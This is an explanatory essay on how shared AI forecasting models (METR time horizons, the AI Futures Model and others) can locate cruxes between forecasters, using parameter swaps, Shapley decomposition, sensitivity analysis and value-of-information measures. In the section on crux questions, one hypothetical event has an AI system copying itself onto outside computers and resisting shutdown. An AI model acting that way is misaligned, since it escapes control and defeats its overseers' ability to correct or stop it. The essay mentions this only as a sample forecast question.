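# Can shared AI forecasting models show where forecasters disagree?

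## Cruxes, forecasting models and the dispute over AI's future

Researchers disagree about when artificial intelligence will match the best human experts, how fast it will improve after that, and how dangerous the result will be. Some have written down their reasoning as forecasting models, which are sets of equations that turn assumptions about quantities such as computing power and research effort into a date or a probability. These models are often on public web pages, and part of their appeal is that two people who disagree about the date could put their own numbers into the same equations and find out which number accounts for their disagreement.

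In a typical case from November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, discussed the next few years on a podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), traced their main disagreement to the probability that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Their dates are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

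It is hard to tell from these numbers why the two disagree. An intelligence explosion before 2029 requires AI to take over AI research in time and progress to accelerate strongly afterwards. Its probability is the probability of the takeover multiplied by the probability of the acceleration given the takeover. Someone who gives 80% to the takeover and 25% to the acceleration arrives at 20%, as does someone who reverses those numbers. They would report the same forecast but disagree about both steps, and different news would change their minds.

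When asked for a reason, Erdil named the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which the stock of computing chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses it so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continues for many orders of magnitude, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify giving this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot. This narrows the dispute considerably, but Erdil's 10–20% covers both steps, so it could be low because he expects full automation to come late or because he expects the feedback loop to be weak.

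### What counts as a crux

A *crux* is a question that two people disagree about and whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one of them. The term comes from "double crux", a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit, taught at its workshops on reasoning. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) explained it to the public. Two people disagree about a statement A, such as that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for another statement, B, that they also disagree about, where the believer in A would drop it on learning that B is false and the doubter would accept A on learning that B is true. In the example, B might be that uniforms smooth over class distinctions by making it harder for students to judge one another by their clothes.

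Sabien counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled it, because the two people now agree that A depends on B. If both people think A and B are either both true or both false, switching from A to B helps only if B is easier to check, so the technique asks for a B that is more concrete than A. If B is still too vague, they look for a C and then a D until they reach something they can research. They should also attach numbers to their claims and discuss what someone could observe.

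The evidence that double crux works comes from experience in workshops. The post reports no measured results and acknowledges that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of the method. It also notes that some people have no single crux, only something like eight considerations of which any five would be enough. AI forecasts often rest on several considerations in this way.

Asking forecasters for their cruxes may also fail to bring up the right ones. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models make repeated forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then compared the cruxes that a model predicted in advance with the factual questions on which the forecasts split. The two lists overlapped less than they would have after a random shuffle. People may well identify their own cruxes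 better than these models did. Still, a written forecasting model lets anyone change an input and see whether the forecast moves, which introspection does not.

In the dispute over AI, "crux" has two meanings. A *parameter crux* is a quantity inside a shared model whose disputed value accounts for much of the gap between two forecasts. For Erdil and Kokotajlo, a natural candidate is how much extra progress comes from extra research effort when computing power stays fixed. A *crux question* is a forecasting question about an observable event, chosen because its answer should change beliefs about a larger question. An example is whether any company will have handed all its AI research to AI by the end of 2027. A "no" would count against Kokotajlo's view, while a "yes" would remove one possible reason for Erdil's doubt.

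Not every prediction helps settle a disagreement between forecasters. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Anyone who expects superintelligence that year must expect the same, so success would be little evidence for one view over the other. Two people can compare their parameter values in an afternoon, without waiting for events, but a parameter may be a quantity that nobody has managed to measure.

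Whether something is a crux also depends on the conclusion in question. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan under either one. The probability is therefore a crux for their forecasts but not for the conclusion that society needs a plan.

### Timelines, takeoff and time horizon

*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. *Takeoff* refers to both the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability and the speed of that change. The same evidence can shift views on one more than the other. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but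 only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

The structure of the feedback loop explains why. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which yields more capable AI. The report convinced Davidson that capability turns into labour much more readily than expected. It gave less information about whether that labour will keep producing results if computing power for experiments runs short, which could still stall the loop. A reader of the same report could reasonably expect automated research within a year or two and no explosion after it.

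Much of the evidence on timelines comes from measuring an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve relating its probability of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%.

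A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Each is self-contained, software can score the result, and the human professionals start without background, as a new hire would. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

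The 2025 paper found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available systems had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its older ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

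### From a trend line to an explicit model

An *explicit model* is a set of written equations that turns stated inputs into a forecast, so that anyone can change an input and rerun it. The time horizon supplies a very small one. Suppose that AI will be able to do a programmer's whole job once its horizon reaches H hours. If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, then

months to wait = d × log₂(H / 27)

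If the target horizon H is 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the doubling time d is 3.6 months, the horizon must double a little over six times. That takes 22 months and gives a date in autumn 2028.

Two forecasters could both say mid-2030 while disagreeing about both inputs. One accepts the figure of 2,000 hours but thinks doublings will slow to one every seven months. The other expects the 3.6-month pace to hold but thinks the job requires a horizon of 120,000 hours, about sixty working years. Both sets of assumptions imply a wait of about 43 or 44 months. If METR's next few reports again put the doubling time at 3.6 months, the first forecaster would have to move their date earlier, while the second would have no reason to change theirs.

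This equation is much too simple to represent the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil says they disagree about the effect of AI on AI research, and the equation has no term for that effect, so no values of d and H could express the disagreement. Representing it would require adding the feedback loop and several more inputs, some of which would be little better than guesses.

The published models developed in roughly that direction. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI of human ability, and gave a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept the computing requirement and added the feedback from AI taking over a growing share of research tasks. It gave a date of about 2040 on Davidson's own settings. GATE (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, took a similar approach and gives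 2034 on its median settings. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, extrapolated METR's time horizons instead of using the brain comparison, and gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for AI that outperforms human programmers. The same group's AI Futures Model (December 2025) combined timelines and takeoff in one set of equations. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had, mostly because of changes to the equations for automated research and less because of new data.

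Readers can run several of these models themselves. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a "playground" for the Full Takeoff Model, where visitors enter their own values and see how the results change. The site also summarises 10,000 sets of sampled inputs and ranks the inputs by importance, in an analysis Epoch AI calls superficial.

### Locating a disagreement, closing it, and being right

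The AI Futures Model's builders invite anyone who disagrees with their guesses to change them. Such invitations rest on a testable claim that people who share a model have to name the quantity they dispute. A skeptic who thinks the model's timelines are too short has to express that as a change to an input, such as a doubling time of seven months, and a proponent can then ask why they chose that number.

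If the claim is true, shared models can show where forecasters disagree, but the forecasts may still not converge. Erdil and Kokotajlo partly located their disagreement in the first minutes of a podcast, without running a model, and their probabilities remained far apart. A model therefore has to reveal more than a good interviewer could, perhaps by showing how much of the gap the feedback loop explains and how much comes from somewhere else. That would be useful even if neither forecaster changed their mind, because researchers would know what to measure next. Forecasting tournaments and structured collaborations between opponents have produced little convergence on AI risk.

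Neither achievement makes a forecast correct. Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project publish forecasts from a common model, each using their own settings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was now speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. That estimate is loose, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It still badly surprised the group, which had stated its assumptions openly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability below 4% to an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 or more by November.

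Because Lifland and colleagues had written their numbers down, they could at least see how far off their forecast was. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also tried different parameter values and equations in the model to find the source of the error, but reached no strong conclusion about whether the values or the equations were at fault.

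## How a shared model divides a disagreement among its parameters

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, using the same model, had a median of mid-2030. A reader asked in the comments whether a few key disagreements explained the difference, and how large each one was. One way to answer is a *parameter swap*, which means replacing one forecaster's value for an input with the other's, rerunning the model and recording how far the forecast moves.

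The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who disagree about when AI will be able to do a programmer's whole job. Both extrapolate time horizons with the earlier equation, which amounts to:

months to wait = doublings still needed × months per doubling

Ana and Ben both start from a horizon of 16 hours. Ana thinks the job requires a horizon of 256 hours, which is 4 doublings away, and that each doubling takes 4 months, so her forecast is 16 months. Ben thinks the job requires 16,384 hours, which is 10 doublings away, and that each doubling takes 9 months. His forecast is 90 months, 74 months longer than Ana's.

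Forecasters do use models this small. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) built one around coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With Kokotajlo's settings, uplift is 2 now, the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, and full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

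### Swapping one parameter at a time

Ana's and Ben's values can combine in four ways.

| Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Ana) | 4 (Ana) | 16 |
| 10 (Ben) | 4 (Ana) | 40 |
| 4 (Ana) | 9 (Ben) | 36 |
| 10 (Ben) | 9 (Ben) | 90 |

If Ana adopts Ben's threshold first, her forecast rises by 24 months, from 16 to 40. Adopting his doubling time then adds 50 months. If she adopts his doubling time first, it adds only 20 months, and the threshold then adds 54. Someone who tried only one order could report that the doubling time explains about two-thirds of the gap, or that the threshold explains almost three-quarters of it.

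The results differ because the model multiplies the two inputs. Ben's six extra doublings would add 24 months at Ana's pace, and his slower pace would add 20 months over Ana's four doublings, for a total of 44. The other 30 months are the *interaction*, which arises only because Ben and Ana disagree about both inputs. Ben expects each of the six extra doublings to take five months longer than it would at Ana's pace, and 6 × 5 = 30.

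The size of the interaction also depends on how they measure the gap. Ben's wait is 5.625 times as long as Ana's. His threshold multiplies the wait by 2.5 and his doubling time multiplies it by 2.25, regardless of which is changed first, so there is no interaction when the gap is measured as a ratio. But people usually care about dates, and then someone has to decide how to treat the 30-month interaction.

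### Dividing up the interaction

One option is to report individual effects and interactions separately. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) does this for models of climate and the economy, using *finite-change* indices to split the difference between two runs. For Ana and Ben, the 74-month difference splits into 24 months for the threshold, 20 for the doubling time and 30 for their interaction. An input's total effect includes its interactions, so it is 54 months for the threshold and 50 for the doubling time. These total effects add up to 104 months, more than the actual difference, because both include the 30-month interaction.

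The other option is to average over both orders. The threshold adds 24 months when it is changed first and 54 when it is changed second, for an average of 39. The doubling time adds 20 months when changed first and 50 when changed second, for an average of 35. These averages add up to 74 months, with half of the interaction assigned to each input.

This is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint cost or gain among the players in a cooperative game. Lenders face a similar problem when they must tell a rejected applicant why a formula scored them below an approved one. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) solves it by dividing the difference between the two scores among the inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the version that switches inputs between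 two complete settings Baseline Shapley. Its shares always add up to the full difference, and an input that the model ignores gets zero. They prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of such conditions, including that if the output rises with an input, raising that input never lowers its share.

A different list of conditions leads to *integrated gradients*, which moves all the inputs from one setting to the other together, in a straight line, and adds up each input's effect along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x + y)³ as x goes from 0 to 5 and y from 0 to 1. The output rises by 216. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 of this to x and 46 to y, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36. Neither result is wrong, because the methods answer slightly different questions, a point *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes about attribution methods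 in general.

For comparing forecasters, the Shapley average has the practical advantage that units don't affect it, because it uses only the four forecasts in the table. If Ana and Ben enter the threshold in doublings, integrated gradients gives the same split as the Shapley average, with 39 months attributed to the threshold and 35 to the doubling time. If they enter it in hours, integrated gradients attributes 31 months to the threshold and 43 to the doubling time, so the doubling time becomes the larger crux.

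The exact calculation needs a model run for every combination of the two forecasters' values, so the number of runs doubles with each input on which they differ. If they differed on all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, it would need about 8.6 billion runs, which would take more than 270 years at one second each. Two forecasters who differ on only five inputs need 32 runs, because the inputs they agree on don't have to be swapped. When they differ on many more, averaging over a random sample of the orders in which to swap the inputs gives a good approximation.

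Some of the combinations may describe worlds that neither person believes in. Suppose Ben expects slow doublings because he thinks long tasks are especially hard to train on, and sets a high threshold for the same reason. Then neither he nor Ana believes the row that combines his doubling time with her threshold. The two inputs reflect one disagreement, so it would be better to swap them together and attribute all 74 months to Ben's view of long tasks.

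### Sensitive inputs and disputed inputs

When the differences are small, there is a shortcut. The *sensitivity* of a forecast to an input is how far the forecast moves per unit of change in that input. Then

gap ≈ sum over all inputs of (sensitivity × difference between the two values)

At Ana's settings, one more doubling adds 4 months, and one more month per doubling also adds 4 months, because she has four doublings to go. The formula therefore gives 4 × 6 + 4 × 5 = 44 months, which is 30 too few because it leaves out the interaction. At Ben's settings it gives 9 × 6 + 10 × 5 = 104, which is 30 too many. Sensitivities taken halfway between them give 6.5 × 6 + 7 × 5 = 39 + 35 = 74, the same split as the Shapley average. The match is exact because this model multiplies two inputs, and it does not hold for more complicated equations. The formula can also be badly wrong when differences are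 large. If Ana enters the threshold in hours, the formula gives about 364 months as the effect of switching to Ben's value, when the true figure is 24.

Still, the formula shows what makes a parameter a crux. It contributes to the gap only if the forecast is sensitive to it and the two people disagree about it. Ana's and Ben's forecasts are both sensitive to the starting horizon. If the true figure were 8 hours instead of 16, Ana's forecast would be 4 months later and Ben's 9 months later. But they both use 16, so swapping one person's value for the other's changes neither forecast.

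The starting horizon still matters, and it is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Estimated doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months at Ana's doubling time and 11 at Ben's. Measuring the starting horizon better could therefore improve both forecasts while doing little to explain why they differ.

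The current uplift could easily be a crux in the coding uplift model. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was biased downwards, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other inputs held fixed, full automation of coding is 44 months away if the current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4.

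People also dispute some inputs that barely affect the answer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, cuts the AI Futures Model down to 8 parameters. One sets how much research progress comes from labour and how much from computing power. Economists could argue about that split, but it has little effect on the predicted date because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model. The date depends much more on how fast software improvements get harder to find and how readily better AI turns into more automation.

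As with Erdil and Kokotajlo, whether an input is a crux depends on the conclusion. Suppose Ana and Ben only need to know whether AI will reach the milestone within five years. Ana says yes and Ben says no. If they learn that Ana is right about either input, Ben's forecast drops to 36 or 40 months and he changes his answer to yes. If they learn that Ben is right about one input, Ana's forecast rises to 36 or 40 months, but her answer is still yes. Each input is a crux because settling it could change Ben's answer, but they would agree only if it were settled in Ana's favour.

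### Why standard sensitivity analysis answers a different question

Many modellers publish a ranking of which inputs matter most, often using *variance-based* sensitivity analysis. They give each input a range of possible values, run the model many times and measure how much the output varies. As *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains, an input's first-order Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that comes from that input alone:

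Sᵢ = Var(E[output | input i]) / Var(output)

If these indices add up to one, the inputs do not interact, though *sensobol* (2021) notes that this is rare in real models.

A Sobol' analysis measures which parameters make one person unsure, so it can miss a crux, which is a parameter that makes two people differ. Suppose Ana is certain that the job needs 4 more doublings and Ben is certain that it needs 10. Both think that a doubling could take anywhere from 3 to 9 months, with every value equally likely. A Sobol' analysis of either forecast attributes all the variance to the doubling time and none to the number of doublings. Yet Ana's average forecast is 24 months and Ben's is 60, and the entire difference comes from the number of doublings.

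Another option is to pool their views, giving each person's value for each input an equal chance. With the original numbers, the threshold then explains 51% of the variance, the doubling time 41% and the interaction 8%. This comes closer to answering the right question, but variance squares the effects, so the interaction looks minor even though it made up 30 of the 74 months.

The ranking also depends on the ranges the modeller chose, so someone less sure about one input would get different indices from the same equations. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) studies this problem using a climate model by the economist William Nordhaus. With Nordhaus's own distributions, the first-order indices add up to 0.93, so interactions between inputs matter little.

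Swapping one parameter at a time can mislead when a forecast is a probability distribution and people report its median. Suppose Ben thinks that a chip shortage and a data shortage each have a 40% chance, independently, and that each would delay the milestone by 24 months. Ana expects neither. If she adopts only Ben's view of chips, her median does not move, because she still gives a 60% chance to no delay. The same is true if she adopts only his view of data. If she adopts both, the chance of no delay falls to 36%, and her median moves back by 24 months. Each disagreement looks irrelevant by itself, though together they account for the whole gap. The mean delay does add up, because each shortage adds 9.6 months to it whether or not the other is included. The Shapley average can still divide the change in the median, giving 12 months to each shortage.

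How a disagreement divides among parameters also depends on which point of the forecasts is compared. In August 2026, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for full automation of coding were 26 months apart. The dates by which they gave it a 10% chance were 5 months apart, and the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance were about 40 years apart. A parameter that explains why Lifland's distribution runs to 2070 may explain little of the gap in medians. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) treats sensitivity at a chosen point of the distribution as a separate problem from explaining variance, and forecasters who compare medians need to make the same distinction.

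### The equation decides what counts as a crux

The example so far assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Some forecasters expect *superexponential growth*, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose each takes 10% less. Ana's first doubling still takes 4 months, but her second takes 3.6 and her third 3.24. Her four doublings now take 13.8 months in total, only slightly less than the original 16. The difference is larger over ten doublings, which would take about 26 months instead of 40.

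Starting from Ana's settings, the threshold dispute now accounts for about 12 months, down from 24. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months, so even if Ben raised his threshold to a million working years, that would add at most 26 months to Ana's forecast.

If Ben uses the new equation too, his forecast falls from 90 months to 59. The Shapley average now attributes 20 months of the disagreement to the threshold and 25 to the doubling time. The doubling time has therefore replaced the threshold as the larger crux, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed any values. The advice they get about what to investigate would depend on which equation they used.

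### Turning a structural disagreement into a parameter

A *structural disagreement* is a dispute about which equations or causes belong in a model. Ana and Ben can handle theirs with a *nested model*, a larger model that contains both of their equations as special cases. They add a parameter r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. Setting r to 1 gives the original equation, and setting it to 0.9 gives the accelerating one. Their disagreement about which equation to use becomes a disagreement about the value of r, which they can swap like any other parameter.

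Suppose Ana believes in the acceleration and Ben does not. Ana's forecast is then 13.8 months and Ben's is still 90, a gap of 76 months. Giving up the acceleration would add only about 2 months to Ana's forecast, while accepting it would subtract 31 months from Ben's, because his has more doublings to speed up. Averaged over all six orders in which the three parameters can be swapped, the threshold and the doubling time each account for about 31 months of the gap and the acceleration for 14.

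The AI Futures Model has a similar parameter for time horizons, and METR found that changing it could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

A nested model can also show that a structural disagreement makes little difference. The AI Futures Model uses a formula called constant elasticity of substitution to combine research labour and computing power, with a parameter ρ that sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, in which unlimited computing power produces unlimited progress even if labour stays fixed. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one eventually limits how much the other can contribute. The model's median for ρ is −0.15, with a plausible range that includes zero.

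Kwa asked Lifland why the model did not just use Cobb–Douglas. Lifland replied that Cobb–Douglas implies unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress, which Lifland thought implausible. Kwa was less sure, but pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period, so the choice has little effect on most of the results. They could therefore argue about dates without settling this disagreement.

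Critics can also add a parameter. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, argued that AI will be slow to learn which experimental results translate into real value, because real value is hard to measure. The AI Futures Model uses a single rate for how fast AI improves in research taste, its term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. That rate is 3 standard deviations, on the scale of human researchers, per year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin split this skill in two and lowered the rate to 0.5 for the part concerned with real value. In this version, AI that matches top experts at almost everything arrives in February 2029. With the lowered rate set back to 3, it arrives in June 2027, close to the original model's July 2027. The lower rate therefore adds about 20 months to the forecast, and supporters and opponents of the objection can debate what that rate should be.

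Each parameter added by nesting makes the model harder to understand, and there may be no known way to measure it. Kwa built the 8-parameter model partly because the 33-parameter one was so complex. Nesting also can't capture some disagreements. For example, no value of r would express Kwa's view that time horizon is too poorly defined to support the extrapolation, and the simpler model does not use time horizon at all.

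### Where parameter swaps can mislead

People can agree on a date for incompatible reasons, as with the two mid-2030 forecasts earlier. Swapping their parameters reveals the difference. If Cara expects 4 doublings at 9 months each and Dan expects 9 doublings at 4 months each, they both forecast 36 months, but Dan's threshold adds an average of 32.5 months to Cara's forecast and his doubling time removes the same amount, so it helps to compare inputs even when the outputs match. Agreement between methods also calls for caution. Lifland and colleagues found that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates for automated coding, and took this as somewhat encouraging. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method.

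A more serious problem is that people can choose their inputs to get the date they already believe in. Given a date and either of the two inputs, division gives the other. In a model this small, the result often looks absurd. If Ben wants to keep his 90 months but has to accept 4-month doublings, he needs 22.5 of them, which means a threshold of about 47,000 working years. Inputs chosen this way are much easier to hide in a larger model. If the wait were the product of ten inputs, raising each by 19% would turn Ana's 16 months into Ben's 90, and no single value would look strange. A swap would then show ten small cruxes, none of which was Ben's real reason for his date.

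Outsiders often cannot tell whether a forecaster has chosen a parameter to fit a date they already expected. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. That could be a sound inference about how much ability the job takes, or a general feeling that the date was near, expressed by changing the most flexible input. Reasoning backwards from a date is not always wrong. Someone with good independent grounds for expecting a late date should conclude that at least one input is higher than it looks. But the crux of the disagreement is then those grounds rather than the parameters.

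The best way to check whether an input is a crux is to change it and see whether the forecaster accepts the new forecast. If Ben became convinced that doublings take 4 months, the model's forecast would be 40 months. The doubling time was a crux if he accepts something close to that, but not if he raises his threshold until the forecast is back at 90 months. Forecasters can make such adjustments harder by writing down each input and their reason for it before they see the result, and by saying in advance what evidence would change that input.

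Ana and Ben might also use the same word for different things. In a note on the limits of its time horizon measure, METR (2026) says a three-year horizon could mean that AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, so its data cannot show which reading is right. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Ana's and Ben's thresholds differ by a factor of 64, so they might not disagree about AI at all if Ana is thinking of pure coding and Ben of everything a programmer does on a screen.

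A swap would still attribute 39 months to "the threshold", and the number would look just as precise. Forecasters can avoid this problem by defining each input by how someone would measure it, and splitting it in two if their definitions differ. They can also switch to a quantity with a clearer meaning. Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift partly because they are much less uncertain about which level of uplift corresponds to full automation than about which time horizon does.

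Finally, the model may leave out the cause that one person cares about most. Kwa's simpler model has no feedback from the wider economy. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down, but the model has no parameter for a deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects one might raise the doubling time instead, and their opponent would then cite METR's measurements of past doublings, which have no bearing on a future pause.

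Forecasters can guard against this by publishing both the model's output and their *all-things-considered forecast*, the one they hold after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Suppose Ana adjusts her forecast from 16 months to 20, while Ben, who expects governments to intervene, adjusts his from 90 to 120. Of the 100 months now between them, the threshold accounts for 39, the doubling time for 35, and things outside the model for the other 26. Even if they agreed on both parameters, they would still be more than two years apart and would need to discuss whether governments will intervene.

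## Measuring how much a crux question would settle

Ana and Ben can't find out whether governments will intervene by swapping their doubling times. They need a crux question about an event they can both observe. A question can sound important even though its answer would change nobody's mind, so forecasters compare the many candidates with two measures. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to one question to improve or change their belief about another. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's beliefs, on average.

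### What one forecaster expects to learn

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A possible crux question is whether, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Nora gives this a 30% chance. She would raise her probability of catastrophe to 34% if it happened and lower it to 14% if it did not.

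Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define VOI as the expected reduction in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a probability x is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Entropy is 0 bits for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. Let p be the person's current probability of catastrophe, q their probability that the crux event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of catastrophe they would hold if it did or did not happen. Then

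VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Nora's current entropy is 0.722 bits. It would be 0.925 bits if the event happened and 0.584 bits if it did not. Weighted by the probability she gives the event, the average is 0.686 bits. The VOI is therefore 0.036 bits, or about 5% of her uncertainty.

A "yes" would leave Nora less certain than she is now, because 34% is closer to 50% than 20% is. She would still have learned something, and a second way of calculating VOI makes this visible. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a belief has moved, and it is never negative. If p′ is the new belief, it equals

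p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

A "yes" would move Nora by 0.077 bits and a "no" by 0.018. The average at her odds is again 0.036.

Sam is a skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and the crux event at 5%. If the event happened, he would raise his probability of catastrophe to 1%. If it didn't, he would lower it to about 0.05%, because his two possible beliefs, weighted by their likelihood, must average 0.1%. Sam's VOI is only 0.0012 bits, a thirtieth of Nora's. But he has very little uncertainty to begin with, and learning the answer would remove over 10% of it on average, about twice Nora's share.

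For this reason, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports VOI both as a raw number and as a percentage of the maximum possible for each person. The study brought together people with views like Nora's and Sam's, and was done for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches forecasting methods. It uses base-10 logarithms, so its raw figures are about 0.3 times what they would be in bits.

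VOI weights each possible change of mind by how likely the person thinks it is. Sam would become ten times as worried if the event happened, but VOI gives this change little weight because he gives the event only a 5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for an event that would greatly raise a person's estimate of the risk, however unlikely that person thinks the event is. Someone designing an early-warning system might care more about red flags than about VOI.

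### Why each side expects the other to move

Nora and Sam are now 19.9 percentage points apart, and the answer to the crux question would change that gap.

| | Nora | Sam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| If the event happens | 34% | 1% | 33 |
| If it does not | 14% | about 0.05% | 13.95 |

The expected gap depends on whose odds they use for the event:

- Nora's odds: 0.30 × 33 + 0.70 × 13.95 = 19.7 points
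- Sam's odds: 0.05 × 33 + 0.95 × 13.95 = 14.9 points

Nora therefore expects the answer to leave them about as far apart as they are now, while Sam expects it to close a quarter of the gap. Their expectations differ because neither can expect their own belief to move on average. Nora will end up at 34% or 14%, which average 20% at her odds. If she expected to end up at 15% on average, she should already be at 15%. Sam thinks she will probably get the reassuring answer, so at his odds her two possible beliefs average 15%. Nora expects Sam's belief to rise from 0.1% to an average of 0.34%.

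Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*. Dai and colleagues checked it in a betting market, using 2,088 cases where news had answered a crux question. Whatever the price was beforehand, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of it.

People's own forecasts can violate the property. One skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.000001%, but then estimated perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic realised that the forecast might therefore already be too low and raised it tenfold.

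The amount by which one person expects the other to move has a simple formula:

expected movement = difference in their probabilities for the event × difference the answer makes to the other person's belief

Nora and Sam differ by 25 points on the chance of the event. The answer makes a 20-point difference to Nora's belief, so Sam expects her belief to fall by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. It makes less than a one-point difference to Sam's belief, so Nora expects his to move by only about 0.24 points. This formula has the same form as the earlier one for parameters. If Nora and Sam agreed on the chance of the event, neither would expect the answer to bring them closer, though both could still learn a lot from it.

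### How VOD combines the two views

To rank questions for a pair of people, it helps to have one number instead of two. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate VOD as the disagreement now minus the disagreement they expect once the question has an answer:

VOD = D(now) − c × D(if yes) − (1 − c) × D(if no)

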